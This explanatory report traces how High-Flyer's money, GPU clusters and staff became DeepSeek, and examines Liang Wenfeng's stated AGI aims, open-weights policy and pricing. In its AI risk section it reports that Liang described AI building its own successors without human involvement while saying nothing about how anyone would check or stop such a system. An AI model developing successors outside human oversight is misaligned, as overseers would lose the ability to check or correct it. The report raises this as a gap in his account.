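# How and why the hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI

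## How High-Flyer's money, chips and staff became DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of High-Flyer (幻方量化), a hedge fund that trades Chinese shares by computer. High-Flyer's co-founder Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. The company builds large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write code or work through a problem.

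Most people outside China first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost, and US technology shares lost nearly $1 trillion in a sell-off on 27 January, as Jiang, Cao and colleagues recount in *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative*. By then, Liang had spent about ten years accumulating chips, engineers and trading income.

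### The fund

Liang, born in 1985, comes from Zhanjiang, a poor city in the southern province of Guangdong, where his father taught primary school. He studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and stayed on for a master's degree. According to a January 2025 Bloomberg profile, republished by TechCentral, he and two classmates began dabbling in Chinese shares in 2008. They first picked trades by judgement, then tried arbitrage (profiting from small price gaps between related securities). In 2015 they settled on a systematic method and founded High-Flyer.

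A quantitative fund, or quant fund, trades on signals that a mathematical or machine-learning model computes from data. *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, dates the start of quant funds in China to April 2010, when futures on a Chinese share index began trading and gave funds a way to hedge against a falling market. Almost all the leading Chinese quant funds had founders with experience at American or European hedge funds, but High-Flyer was the exception, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), a long interview with Liang for Waves (暗涌), part of the business outlet 36Kr.

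High-Flyer's first model used factors calculated from prices and trading volumes. A factor is a measurable property of a share that helps to predict its return. The team tried machine learning in 2016 to find factors that people had missed, and put it into the fund's products in 2018. Clients liked the results. According to a 2020 brochure cited in the Bloomberg profile, the flagship product beat its index by 120 percentage points over three years.

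By 2021 High-Flyer managed about 100 billion yuan. 于 and WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* give a figure above 100 billion, while TechCentral gives "more than" 90 billion. The dollar figures vary more, mostly because of exchange rates. Fortune (2025) gives $13.79 billion, which is probably 100 billion yuan converted at 7.25 yuan to the dollar, close to the rate in January 2025.

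Liang could not spend those 100 billion yuan on AI, except for whatever the partners had invested themselves. Clients own the money in a fund, and the manager earns fees, usually a small percentage of the assets each year plus a share of the gains. A 1% management fee on 100 billion yuan would bring in 1 billion a year before any share of gains, which is about what High-Flyer's second computing cluster cost.

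### Fire-Flyer I and II

A GPU is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. GPUs were designed for graphics, but this ability also suits them to machine learning, and nearly all large AI models are trained on them. Liang told 于 that High-Flyer went from one GPU to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. The firm kept its machines in an outside data centre until it outgrew a few hundred GPUs, then built its own server room.

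High-Flyer founded a separate AI company in 2019 and built Fire-Flyer I (萤火一号, "Firefly" in some translations), which had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. Fire-Flyer II followed in 2021, with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, and cost about 1 billion yuan. Liang bought the chips before the US government began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China.

To train a model on such a cluster, engineers give each GPU a different batch of examples. Each GPU calculates how far off the model's predictions were and which way to adjust each of its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The GPUs then combine these corrections, update the model and repeat the process many thousands of times. A very large model does not fit into one GPU's memory, so engineers must also split the model across several GPUs. With both methods, the GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data, so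 poor connections leave chips idle.

High-Flyer saved its money on the connections between GPUs. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a DeepSeek engineering paper with Liang among its 52 authors, describes the second cluster in detail. Nvidia's server for the A100, the DGX, links eight GPUs with very fast dedicated wiring and has nine network cards. High-Flyer bought the A100 as an ordinary plug-in card (the PCIe version), put eight in a server with one network card, and filled about 1,250 such servers. The cluster needed 122 network switches, while the team estimated that a DGX cluster of that size would have needed 1,320. Each GPU ran at about 83% of the speed of its DGX counterpart on the basic arithmetic of machine learning, but the server cost 60% as much and the whole cluster about half as much. Power use was 40% lower.

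The saving required a lot of software work. Nvidia's standard library for pooling corrections ran badly on this hardware, so the engineers wrote their own, HFReduce, which adds up the corrections on each server's ordinary processor. It moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's library. The builders took all these measurements themselves, and the DGX cluster in the cost comparison was hypothetical. Still, the figures help explain how a hedge fund could afford hardware on a scale that few Chinese companies had reached.

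Fire-Flyer II was not designed mainly for large language models. An and colleagues write that in 2021 most models in common use, such as those for recognising images, had under a billion parameters and needed little memory, so plug-in A100s were enough. The team left room for NVLink bridges, which connect two neighbouring GPUs at high speed, and added them once large language models arrived. It then timed the training of DeepSeekMoE-16B, an early DeepSeek model, on up to 640 of the cluster's GPUs.

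This account is a little less dramatic than the one that circulated after R1. A business partner described Liang to the *Financial Times* as a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips to train his own models, a remark that Ma (2025) repeats in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*. The two accounts are compatible, since "his own models" could include image and trading models, but the engineering paper is better evidence of what the cluster was built to do. Liang himself mostly attributed the purchase to curiosity.

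By 2023 the cluster seemed to put High-Flyer among the few companies in China that could train a large model from scratch. People in the industry commonly believed this took at least 10,000 A100s, and 于 cites a count by the Chinese outlet Caijing Eleven that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs. The threshold was only a rule of thumb, since a single training run takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs, according to An and colleagues. The 10,000 figure comes from research, where several people want to train several models at once and most attempts lead nowhere. A company that only wanted to copy a published model could have managed with far fewer.

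### Losses and retreat

High-Flyer built the cluster in the same year that its growth stopped. In December 2021, after some of its funds had record falls from their peak value, it apologised to clients, saying "We feel deeply guilty." It explained that its AI had mistimed trades and did badly when share prices swung widely. It closed to new money and announced that it would shrink. On 28 January 2022 it publicly denied a rumour that quant funds had coordinated a sell-off and brought the market down. That March its marketing head advised clients who could not tolerate volatility to withdraw their money, which was odd advice from a fund manager, whose fees depend on clients staying invested.

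Liang's trading business also came under mounting regulatory pressure in 2022, according to Jiang and colleagues, and DIGITIMES places a crackdown on quantitative trading after the apology. Some observers think this pushed Liang towards AI, but Fire-Flyer II predates the apology.

In 2024 High-Flyer announced that it would wind down its market-neutral products. A market-neutral fund buys the shares its model selects and bets the same amount against the whole market, usually through index futures, so clients earn only the difference between the return on those shares and the market's return. High-Flyer kept its long-only products, which hold shares and try to beat an index. By January 2025 it managed around 60 billion yuan, down by more than a third from the peak.

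Leaving market-neutral trading had a side effect for DeepSeek. The income of its main backer now rose and fell with the Chinese stock market.

### The founding, late 2022 to July 2023

High-Flyer began recruiting for the project at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became popular. On 11 April 2023 it announced that it would build large models, quoting a line it attributed to the film director François Truffaut about being insanely ambitious and insanely sincere. In May it named the new, independent organisation DeepSeek (深度求索), and on 23 May Waves published the interview in which Liang explained his reasons. The legal entity, whose Chinese name translates roughly as Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Company, dates from July 2023, according to 虎嗅网. Some accounts therefore date DeepSeek's start to May and others to July. WIRED treats the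 company as a continuation of Fire-Flyer, High-Flyer's earlier deep-learning research branch.

Liang told 于 that DeepSeek's first team was in place but short of hands, and that High-Flyer would second some of its people in the early stage. The 2024 cluster paper lists DeepSeek as every author's employer, and uses "we" in describing a machine that the fund had paid for three years earlier. For the other hires, Liang followed High-Flyer's practice of filling most core technical jobs with new graduates and people one or two years out of university. He thought experience was overrated, because an experienced person will say at once how a thing should be done, while a novice has to work it out and may find something better. DeepSeek also recruited doctoral interns and Olympiad medallists. Ma, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that its pay was on the scale of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

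The money came from High-Flyer's research budget. Liang called the fund "one of our funders" and said it also gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity, which it could redirect if necessary. He had talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted a product soon and a way to sell their stake, and he doubted that they would pay for research. How much he needed depended on how ambitious he was. Yu put the cost of starting at 50 million yuan and of one training run at about 10 million, but also asked Liang how he could keep going in a field that cost $300 million to enter. Liang answered that he already had computing power and a team of engineers, which he counted as half of what he needed.

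Liang later recalled that DeepSeek started with little money, few cards and no reputation, according to a transcript that began to circulate in China in July 2026. The transcript is a speech-to-text record of a meeting he held with investors on 20 May. 虎嗅网 published it as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. The description may be fair in comparison with OpenAI or ByteDance, but the claim about cards was plainly untrue by the standards of Chinese start-ups in 2023.

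### What the fund could pay for later

High-Flyer recovered, with assets back above 70 billion yuan. Its funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, second among Chinese quant firms managing more than 10 billion yuan, Bloomberg reported in *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026), citing figures from the consultancy PaiPaiWang. The average may not cover all of High-Flyer's products, because PaiPaiWang counts only those whose managers share their data.

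In the same report, Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund company, estimates that this earned the firm more than $700 million in revenue for the year. The estimate assumes a management fee of 1% and a performance fee of 20%. The figure is roughly consistent with High-Flyer taking its 20% from the whole gain. It would be much lower if the firm takes a share only of what it earns above the index, as a fund that promises to beat an index might. High-Flyer must also pay salaries, taxes and its other owners from this revenue before any of it reaches DeepSeek.

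Even so, $700 million from one good year would be nearly 5 billion yuan at about seven yuan to the dollar, or about five times the cost of Fire-Flyer II.

High-Flyer's returns fell in 2026. In July, all nine of its publicly displayed products lost more than 20%, and eight were down for the year by the end of the month, according to 李 (2026), in *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%*. Funds earn no performance fees on losses. By the end of July, DeepSeek had also taken outside investment for the first time. Liang personally contributed about 20 billion yuan to the round, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026). That is around four times Li's estimate of the fund's annual revenue, so the trading profits of 2025 alone could not have covered it.

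### How many GPUs does DeepSeek have?

The numbers 10,000, 50,000 and 20,000 come up repeatedly. More than one of them could be right, though people often treat them as contradictory.

The figure of 10,000 refers to the A100 chips of 2021. It is the best documented of the three figures because An and colleagues give the number of servers, the wiring and the measured speeds, which would be hard to invent consistently. But it covers one cluster, so it doesn't show how many chips High-Flyer or DeepSeek bought afterwards.

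The figure of 50,000 comes from Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, who estimated in 2024 that DeepSeek had that many GPUs from Nvidia's newer Hopper generation. TechCentral reported the claim differently in January 2025, writing that Patel was "speculating" that DeepSeek needs at least 50,000 H100s, the best-known Hopper chip. This version is about what DeepSeek needs rather than what it owns. It also covers only the H100, while the Hopper family includes the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia weakened in different ways to comply with US export rules. Both versions are an outsider's guesses, and there is no inventory that anyone can check them against.

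The 20,000 figure in the 2026 transcript is in H-equivalents, which convert a mixed stock of chips into the number of Hopper-class GPUs with the same computing power. By Nvidia's published peak speeds, an H100 does about three times as much arithmetic as an A100, so Fire-Flyer II would come to a little over 3,000 H-equivalents. An H20 does about a seventh as much as an H100. If a company owned, for example, 15,000 full-speed Hopper chips and 35,000 H20s, it would have 50,000 Hopper GPUs and 20,000 H-equivalents, and Patel and Liang would both be right.

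The 20,000 figure is uncertain. 虎嗅网 attached a warning to the transcript that specifically covers its numbers, because software had transcribed and tidied the recording. The site's summaries also conflict, with one attributing the 20,000 to DeepSeek and another to China as a whole, which cannot be right. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) pairs the figure with a remark about chasing the Americans with a twentieth of their computing power. Bloomberg had not verified the text when Fortune (2026) carried its report. However, an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told the reporters 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that the meeting took place and that the content was genuine.

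If it is, Liang was speaking to investors whose money he wanted for more chips, which gave him a reason to stress how few he had. A Chinese company with chips under US export controls also has reasons to report a low count. But the investors could ask to see the machines. The figure is probably the best available for 2026, though the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the 10,000 A100s five years earlier.

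## What Liang said he was trying to do

Liang has explained DeepSeek's purpose at length on three known occasions: two interviews with Waves, published in May 2023 and July 2024, and the meeting with investors in May 2026. He named AGI as the goal each time, but his audience and his reasons for pursuing AGI changed over those three years.

### Curiosity, and a conjecture about language

The 2023 interview is the best evidence of why Liang founded the company, because it appeared in the same month that High-Flyer named DeepSeek. But he was speaking on the record, in what 于 calls his first public interview after more than a decade in business, and he was hiring. He said he wanted recruits with passion and solid basic skills, and such people may well prefer a founder who talks about curiosity to one who talks about revenue.

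Liang said AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next, so the question for them was how to do it, not why. He was driven by curiosity about the limits of AI and wanted to test a conjecture. He said that language may be the essence of human intelligence, and that when people believe they are thinking, they may really be weaving language in their heads. If so, human-like AGI could come out of a large language model. A program that learns to continue any text well would have to pick up much of the thinking that produced the text, and nobody would need a separate theory of reasoning.

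He hedged the idea with "may" throughout and did not say what result would prove it wrong. In practice, the test was to build better language models and see where they stopped improving. Models that handle images would come later.

In the nearer term, he also wanted to build an equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4 and, in the process, learn how GPT-4 worked. He said that copying alone would be cheap, since a team could follow published papers or adjust an existing open model, but that research would take more computing power and better people.

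于 suggested to Liang that High-Flyer had bought its 10,000 GPUs to predict prices. Liang replied that pure quantitative investing would need only a few cards. This is hard to take literally, since by his own count the firm had 100 GPUs in 2015, the year he founded it. Perhaps he meant running a finished trading model, which takes far less computing than searching for a good one. He also said the team had done a lot of research outside investing, but his main example was the search for a single framework that could describe the whole financial market. That research is more abstract than choosing trades, but it is still about finance.

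Liang compared the cluster to a family piano, which people buy because they can afford it and someone in the house is eager to play. When Yu pressed him on the cost of open-ended research, he said he probably could not find a commercial reason for it, because basic research returns so little on the money. He added that OpenAI's early backers had not been thinking about returns either. Three years later he told investors that he had no doubt AGI would be enormously valuable commercially. Both statements can be true, since research may be a poor investment for years and still produce something valuable, but each also suited its audience.

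### Originality and imitation

By July 2024, people in Silicon Valley were discussing DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek had released that May. The model was so cheap to use that ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies cut their own prices. Waves went back to ask Liang why he was redesigning models instead of selling applications. His answer was largely about China, according to *Deepseek*, an annotated English translation published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

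Liang thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, not the one or two years people often cited, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed. For thirty years, he said, Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software to "fall out of the sky" every 18 months, though generations of engineers in a Western-led technical community had built it. He argued that as China grew richer, it should contribute instead of free riding.

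Liang estimated that the best Chinese teams needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones. He said weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and learning less from the same data doubled it again. Most Chinese companies copied the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, which Liang thought was reasonable for anyone who wanted a product quickly. But he thought a company that wanted AGI and had limited hardware would have to find better designs.

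DeepSeek had already done some of this. V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has processed so far, and cut the memory this data takes up to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. Liang said the idea began with one young researcher's interest and took a team months to get working. But he did not make the argument about China's role in the 2023 interview, where he said little about the country except that it had plenty of suitable recruits. That argument is better evidence of how he saw DeepSeek after V2 than of why he started it.

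By 2026 he had also changed his view of what was holding China back. In 2024 he said that China had the capital for innovation and lacked only confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. In the 2026 transcript he says that the only gap with the United States is resources, mostly chips, and that even the difference in talent comes from having less computing power to learn on. But he had already called the export bans on advanced chips DeepSeek's real problem in 2024.

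### How far to trust the 2026 transcript

The 2026 transcript is the longest of the three records and the least reliable. According to 凤凰网科技, it spread through the industry on the night of 22 July, two months after the meeting. The original machine transcription did not separate the speakers, and 虎嗅网 published it without checking it against the audio. Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed it.

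The leaked account is still fairly credible. An institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for it to 李 and 温 of National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). They describe a meeting that lasted 3 hours 44 minutes, in which Liang talked for about two and a half hours and then took questions for about an hour. Two reports from before the leak also agree with the account's main message. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) came out two days after the meeting. In June, a source told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI in an online meeting with investors the month before.

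The copies are therefore reliable for the gist of Liang's remarks but not for his exact words. In the copy hosted by Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, Liang describes open-sourcing as a concession to others. The copy on Huxiu (虎嗅网) has an extra "not" in the same sentence, which reverses the meaning. Both copies also date the company's founding to "two years ago", but it was three.

### The ladder to AGI

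In 2024 Liang said that even people inside DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap to AGI. The company had bet on mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), and natural language. By May 2026 he called the route fairly clear. DeepSeek would work only on the "main line" of AGI, which now included multimodality as a component to be added. He excluded video generation, which he considered a good business with little to do with intelligence. He also excluded world models, a loose term for systems that learn how the world behaves, at least for now.

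Liang described the main line as a ladder in which each rung depends on the ones below, with language models at the bottom. The rung for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, so it can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered immediately. He said this had taken AI past the best humans in olympiad mathematics and programming, and had then reached its limit without producing AGI.

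The step for 2026 was agents, which are models that act, for example by running a program or searching for a file, then look at the result and decide what to do next. Liang expected agents to reach a limit too, where they would solve every problem within their range but still be unable to replace an employee.

He explained that employees know things nobody has written down for them. AI already does better than people when given complete context and instructions, he said, but no one can supply all of that. If a manager asks someone to fetch Xiao Wang, an employee who has been at the company for two months knows who that is, while an AI needs to be told Xiao Wang's job, where to look and what to be careful about when asking. A model doesn't build up this knowledge as it works because its parameters normally stay fixed after training. Continual learning, the next step, would let it do so.

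Liang called continual learning a problem rather than a technique, and said that nobody in the world had found a method that worked well. DeepSeek had several promising ideas and had not got any of them to work. The search needed few chips and no dedicated project, only many people thinking about it, and he compared it to a lucky draw that anyone can enter. (The transcript has "CoT", for chain of thought, at this point, but the investor had asked about continual learning.)

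Liang places AI that develops its own successor after continual learning, because he thinks a model that could keep learning would be able to do everything people can do, including build models. Today's agents fall short because they cannot learn effectively from experience. On a research project, for example, an assistant that retained nothing from last month's failed experiments would need a full briefing every morning.

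He called this stage the "singularity", an old term for the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but then said it would be a long, gradual process and not really a singularity. When an investor asked if there would be a critical point, he said there wouldn't, but that progress would be non-linear because AI would speed up AI research.

The stages of continual learning and self-improvement overlap. Liang also said that DeepSeek builds each model first of all to be useful to its own developers, as the fastest way to AGI, and that AI was already a real help to them. Some self-improvement is therefore happening before anyone has solved continual learning. He places AI that does this work without people at a later stage.

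Liang wanted to leave robots that do housework and look after the elderly until the last step, because developing them is hard, tedious work for people, and an AI that could do research might do most of it. He said he preferred this order because it was the easiest and nobody would have to work overtime.

An investor pointed out that humans have had language for only about 100,000 years, after billions of years of evolution, and suggested that AI would eventually have to deal with the physical world as well. Liang agreed, but his reason was that people need food, clothing and somewhere to live, and most of them don't need a computer. He did not say that intelligence requires a body. He also thought DeepSeek could put off multimodality, since a model without it would merely be unable to do some tasks. He kept his 2023 bet on language but no longer justified it by the nature of human thought.

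One much-quoted line about the ladder probably contains a transcription error. In the question session, Liang appears to say that "general intelligence" (通用智能) will be easy once continual learning works, and that building it by hand would be exhausting and take a lot of data and labour. Earlier in the meeting he made the same complaint about "embodied intelligence" (具身智能), meaning robots, and his reply makes much more sense if he meant robots again. 李 and 温 also print "general intelligence" in their article, so the correct wording remains uncertain.

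Leaving robots aside, Liang wanted an AI that could develop DeepSeek's next model for the company, and this was his working definition of AGI. It is narrower than the usual definition, and it would let DeepSeek judge from its own work whether it had reached AGI.

### Was it a change of mind?

The evidence that Liang believed in AI all along comes mostly from statements made after ChatGPT had made the belief respectable. 于 writes, in her own words rather than in a quotation from Liang, that he was already convinced as a student that AI would change the world. Liang told her that insiders date the new era to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, made far fewer errors than its rivals. He also said OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that progress would need a lot of computing power. His memory is not always reliable, as his 2026 remark about having started with few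 cards shows.

Evidence from the time supports part of the story. Liang's 2010 master's thesis, listed in the encyclopedia entry *Liang Wenfeng*, was about tracking moving objects with a cheap motorised camera, so he was working on machine perception two years before AlexNet. According to Fortune, he reportedly began writing AI trading algorithms soon after his degree, and he opened an investment firm called Jacobi in 2013. These facts show a long interest in AI as a tool, but not that he was aiming at AGI.

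The most useful early document is a speech Liang gave to the fund industry on 30 August 2019, which the newsletter Geopolitechs has translated. He described AI as a trading method that had gradually replaced the older factor models after 2017, and said a quant firm's portfolio manager is "essentially a cluster of servers". His ambitions were for the business, and he thought a Chinese fund could one day manage 1 trillion yuan. He did not mention AGI. That omission proves little, since he was speaking to investors at an awards event, but nothing in the speech suggests that trading was already a means to something else.

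Fire-Flyer II's design also weakens the claim about GPT-3. High-Flyer built the cluster mainly for models far smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and saved money on the fast links between chips that training a model of that size normally requires. The purchase fits a general belief in computing power better than a plan to build large language models.

Liang probably thought AI mattered all along, but the first dated evidence of his commitment to AGI comes from the hiring that began in late 2022, after ChatGPT, and the announcement of April 2023. The same is true of his commitment to language models as the way to reach it. He may have held these views privately for years before then.

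### His forecasts

In May 2023 Liang correctly predicted that both large companies and start-ups would have their own large language models by the following year at the latest. By July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's translation, China had seven large-model start-ups including DeepSeek, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were selling access to models in the price war. The forecast was fairly safe, since the big companies had already entered the field when he made it, and many of the new models borrowed Llama's design.

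Liang's 2024 bet on mathematics and code also did well. He called them natural testing grounds for AGI because a program can check its answers and teach itself, as in the board game Go. By his own account, models using chain of thought later overtook the best people in these subjects.

In 2024, Liang was asked about the other six start-ups (Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, 01.AI, Baichuan and StepFun) and said that two or three might survive. By January 2026, Zhipu had gone public, and the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot both spoke at a Beijing summit that month (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). 01.AI was still operating in February, when its chief executive promoted AI agents for businesses (Li, 2026, *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE*). In a July talk, a MiniMax vice president presented it as a language-model company (Xue, 2026, *SHF2026|Mars Xue*).

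Even without counting Baichuan and StepFun, four companies are still in business, which is more than Liang expected. But he may have meant survival in a narrower sense, because he added that others might go through major transformations and that things of value would take on a different form. If surviving means remaining a leading maker of general models, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax most clearly qualify, and his forecast looks about right. He was still predicting a shake-out in 2026, when he told investors that two large companies and two small ones would probably be enough for China.

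Liang said in July 2024 that AGI could take "two, five, or ten years" but would come within our lifetimes. When asked at the investor meeting in May 2026 how much longer it would take, he gave no date. He said Chinese models might match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, but that this would not be AGI, which would at least have to be able to learn continually. By his own standard, the two-year guess had proved wrong by July 2026.

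### AI risk

Liang does not discuss the dangers of AI anywhere in the full 2026 transcript, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also points out. The subject doesn't come up in the two Waves interviews either. This is partly because no one asks him about it in any of the three texts, and even his long opening talk to the investors was partly a response to questions they had already asked. But in that talk he also discussed AI that develops its own successors without human help. He explained why this would be convenient for DeepSeek and said nothing about how anyone would check what such a system was doing or stop it if it went wrong.

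Liang said that the company had begun with great goodwill towards the world and wanted to make something useful to humanity. He mentioned AI replacing employees only as a measure of what AI could do. He described hallucination, when a model states something false as if it were true, as a product problem that better training could reduce. The biggest risk he named was that his staff might leave.

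## Open weights, pricing and the arrival of outside investors

Anyone can download DeepSeek's main models and run them without paying the company. Liang promised in 2024, when DeepSeek had no outside investors, that this would not change. By November 2026 it had raised about 156.5 billion yuan, most of it from outsiders, and was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai.

### What DeepSeek publishes

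For each main model, DeepSeek publishes the weights (the parameters the model learned in training), a technical report on how it built the model, and code for running it. For the V4 series, DeepSeek also offers base models. These have not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so they suit researchers who want to do that training themselves.

DeepSeek keeps its training data and most of its training code private. An outsider can run, study and alter the finished model, but can't rebuild it from scratch or check which texts it learned from. "Open weights" is therefore a more accurate term than "open source", though Liang uses "open source".

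DeepSeek has loosened its licences over time. It released the code for its first models, in late 2023, under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, including sale. It released the weights under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but banned some purposes, such as military ones. V3 had the same arrangement in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek (2025) released R1's weights under the MIT License, and it did the same with an update to V3 in March. The V4 preview of 24 April 2026 also has MIT-licensed weights, according to SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's research firm. So does V4-Pro-0813, the finished version that replaced the larger preview model in August, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026).

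DeepSeek can't take back a model once people have copies of it under this licence, so breaking its promise would affect only future models.

Liang told the investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's published models are identical to the ones it runs itself, and that it would not release a worse version, according to 杭州网's *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (2026). In at least one small exception, DeepSeek offered R1-Lite only as a preview on its own chat service in November 2024, and published the full R1 instead two months later.

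Few people can run these models at home. The sample command on DeepSeek's model card for V4-Pro-0813 splits the model across four data-centre GPUs. Most users therefore pay DeepSeek, or another company that has downloaded the weights, to run it for them.

### Why give the models away?

In the 2023 Waves interview, Liang said DeepSeek planned to share most of its training results. His argument was mainly about the benefit to others. He wanted even small apps to be able to use a large model cheaply, and he did not want a few people and companies to control the technology.

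By 2024 he also argued that openness was good for DeepSeek. Waves asked him what would stop competitors from copying multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving design in V2. He answered, in ChinaTalk's translation, that keeping a model closed protects a lead only temporarily, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, who learned from doing the work and could go on to do the next thing. In his view, DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and engineers enjoyed seeing others follow their ideas. When Waves pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both gone from open to closed, he said DeepSeek would not, because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

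A temporary lead can still be worth a lot of money. Liang said in the same interview that copying takes time and money, and a company with a closed model can charge high prices in the meantime. His point about recruitment is stronger, because researchers care about credit for their work and DeepSeek can let them publish when many richer companies can't.

In 2026, according to 虎嗅网's copy of the transcript, Liang said that an ordinary software company might have a market of a few billion dollars a year and lose most of it by giving its product away. But he said AI might eventually account for 10% of GDP, and no company could keep that much for itself because others would find ways to stop it. He concluded that a company that wants to succeed should limit its own gains.

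Liang called this "restraint" (克制), a strategy of giving up some income now to improve DeepSeek's chances of reaching AGI. The strategy includes open weights, low prices and the decision not to fight ByteDance for the users who rushed to DeepSeek's app in early 2025. He compared such opportunities to sesame seeds, and the larger one still to come to a watermelon.

Even if no company can own the whole market, it doesn't follow that a company should publish its models, since it could keep them private and charge very little. Liang's account of his staff partly explains the decision to publish. He said DeepSeek had no performance targets and that a shared vision, which required openness, held it together. When he cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been, many employees cheered in the company chat.

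According to 虎嗅网's summary, he also said that DeepSeek's strongest future model would be open. But 杭州网 quotes him calling openness the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size, which leaves some doubt about whether he would favor openness at a much larger company.

### The ten-month rule

DeepSeek's prices first drew wide attention in May 2024. According to ChinaTalk's translation, V2 cost about 1 yuan per million tokens to run, roughly a seventh as much as Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. By Liang's account, Zhipu cut a price five days later, but only on an entry-level product. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said the reaction surprised him, and that DeepSeek had simply added a small profit to its costs. He thought the big companies were selling at a loss.

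Liang said in 2026 that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that newly bought hardware pays for itself in ten months. At that rate, hardware that costs 100 million yuan brings in 10 million a month, or 600 million over five years. Liang called this a sixfold profit, though the first 100 million only pays back the purchase. He said DeepSeek's accounts spread the cost of a server over three or five years, and over three years the return falls to 3.6 times the purchase price.

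DeepSeek must also pay for electricity, staff and research, and Liang did not say whether he had already subtracted any of these costs. The calculation also assumes that a server earns as much in its fifth year as in its first, although prices for running AI models have tended to fall. If its income halved every year, the same hardware would bring in only about 230 million yuan over five years. Even so, one person at the meeting said that a ten-month payback was too profitable, and Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices.

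DeepSeek had published a similar calculation in March 2025, for one day of running V3 and R1. It used about 1,800 H800 GPUs on average, which cost $87,072 for the day at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour. If it had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027, or about 6.5 times the cost. This ratio is not directly comparable to Liang's sixfold return, because it compares income with rent, while Liang's figure compares it with the purchase price. DeepSeek's income would have been about $13 per GPU per hour. If a GPU and its share of the server cost $40,000, they would have paid for themselves in just over four months.

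DeepSeek said its real income was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, it offered discounts at night, and its website and app were free. If it earned about 40% of the theoretical figure, payback would take close to ten months. The rule is therefore plausible, but DeepSeek has not published the income figures that would confirm it.

### Can others undercut DeepSeek with its own models?

A company that downloads V4 doesn't have to recover the cost of developing it, so it might be able to sell access for less than DeepSeek does. According to 李 and 温, Liang said other companies' running costs are too high for them to profit at DeepSeek's prices. He thought Alibaba or Tencent would probably pay several times what DeepSeek pays to run the same model. But if DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, he said, a competitor could charge twenty times and win.

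The table applies the ten-month rule to companies that charge DeepSeek's price but need more hardware for the same work. The results depend a good deal on how much more they need. The table leaves out electricity, staff and other costs.

| Hardware cost compared with DeepSeek's | Months to pay back | Return over three years | Return over five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same | 10 | 3.6 times | 6 times |
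| Double | 20 | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| Triple | 30 | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| Four times | 40 | 0.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Six times | 60 | 0.6 times | 1 time |

If hardware lasts three years, a competitor is certain to lose money only once its costs reach about 3.6 times DeepSeek's. A competitor with double DeepSeek's costs could survive and might even charge slightly less.

DeepSeek's cost advantage may not last, since the company keeps publishing the methods behind it. V4-Pro-0813 comes with a module for speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a fast component draft several tokens that the main model then checks together. The model card includes instructions for running the model on SGLang, a free program. NVIDIA was offering the model on its site 11 days after DeepSeek released it, though only as a trial service. Companies outside China can also buy newer chips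 that US export rules bar DeepSeek from buying.

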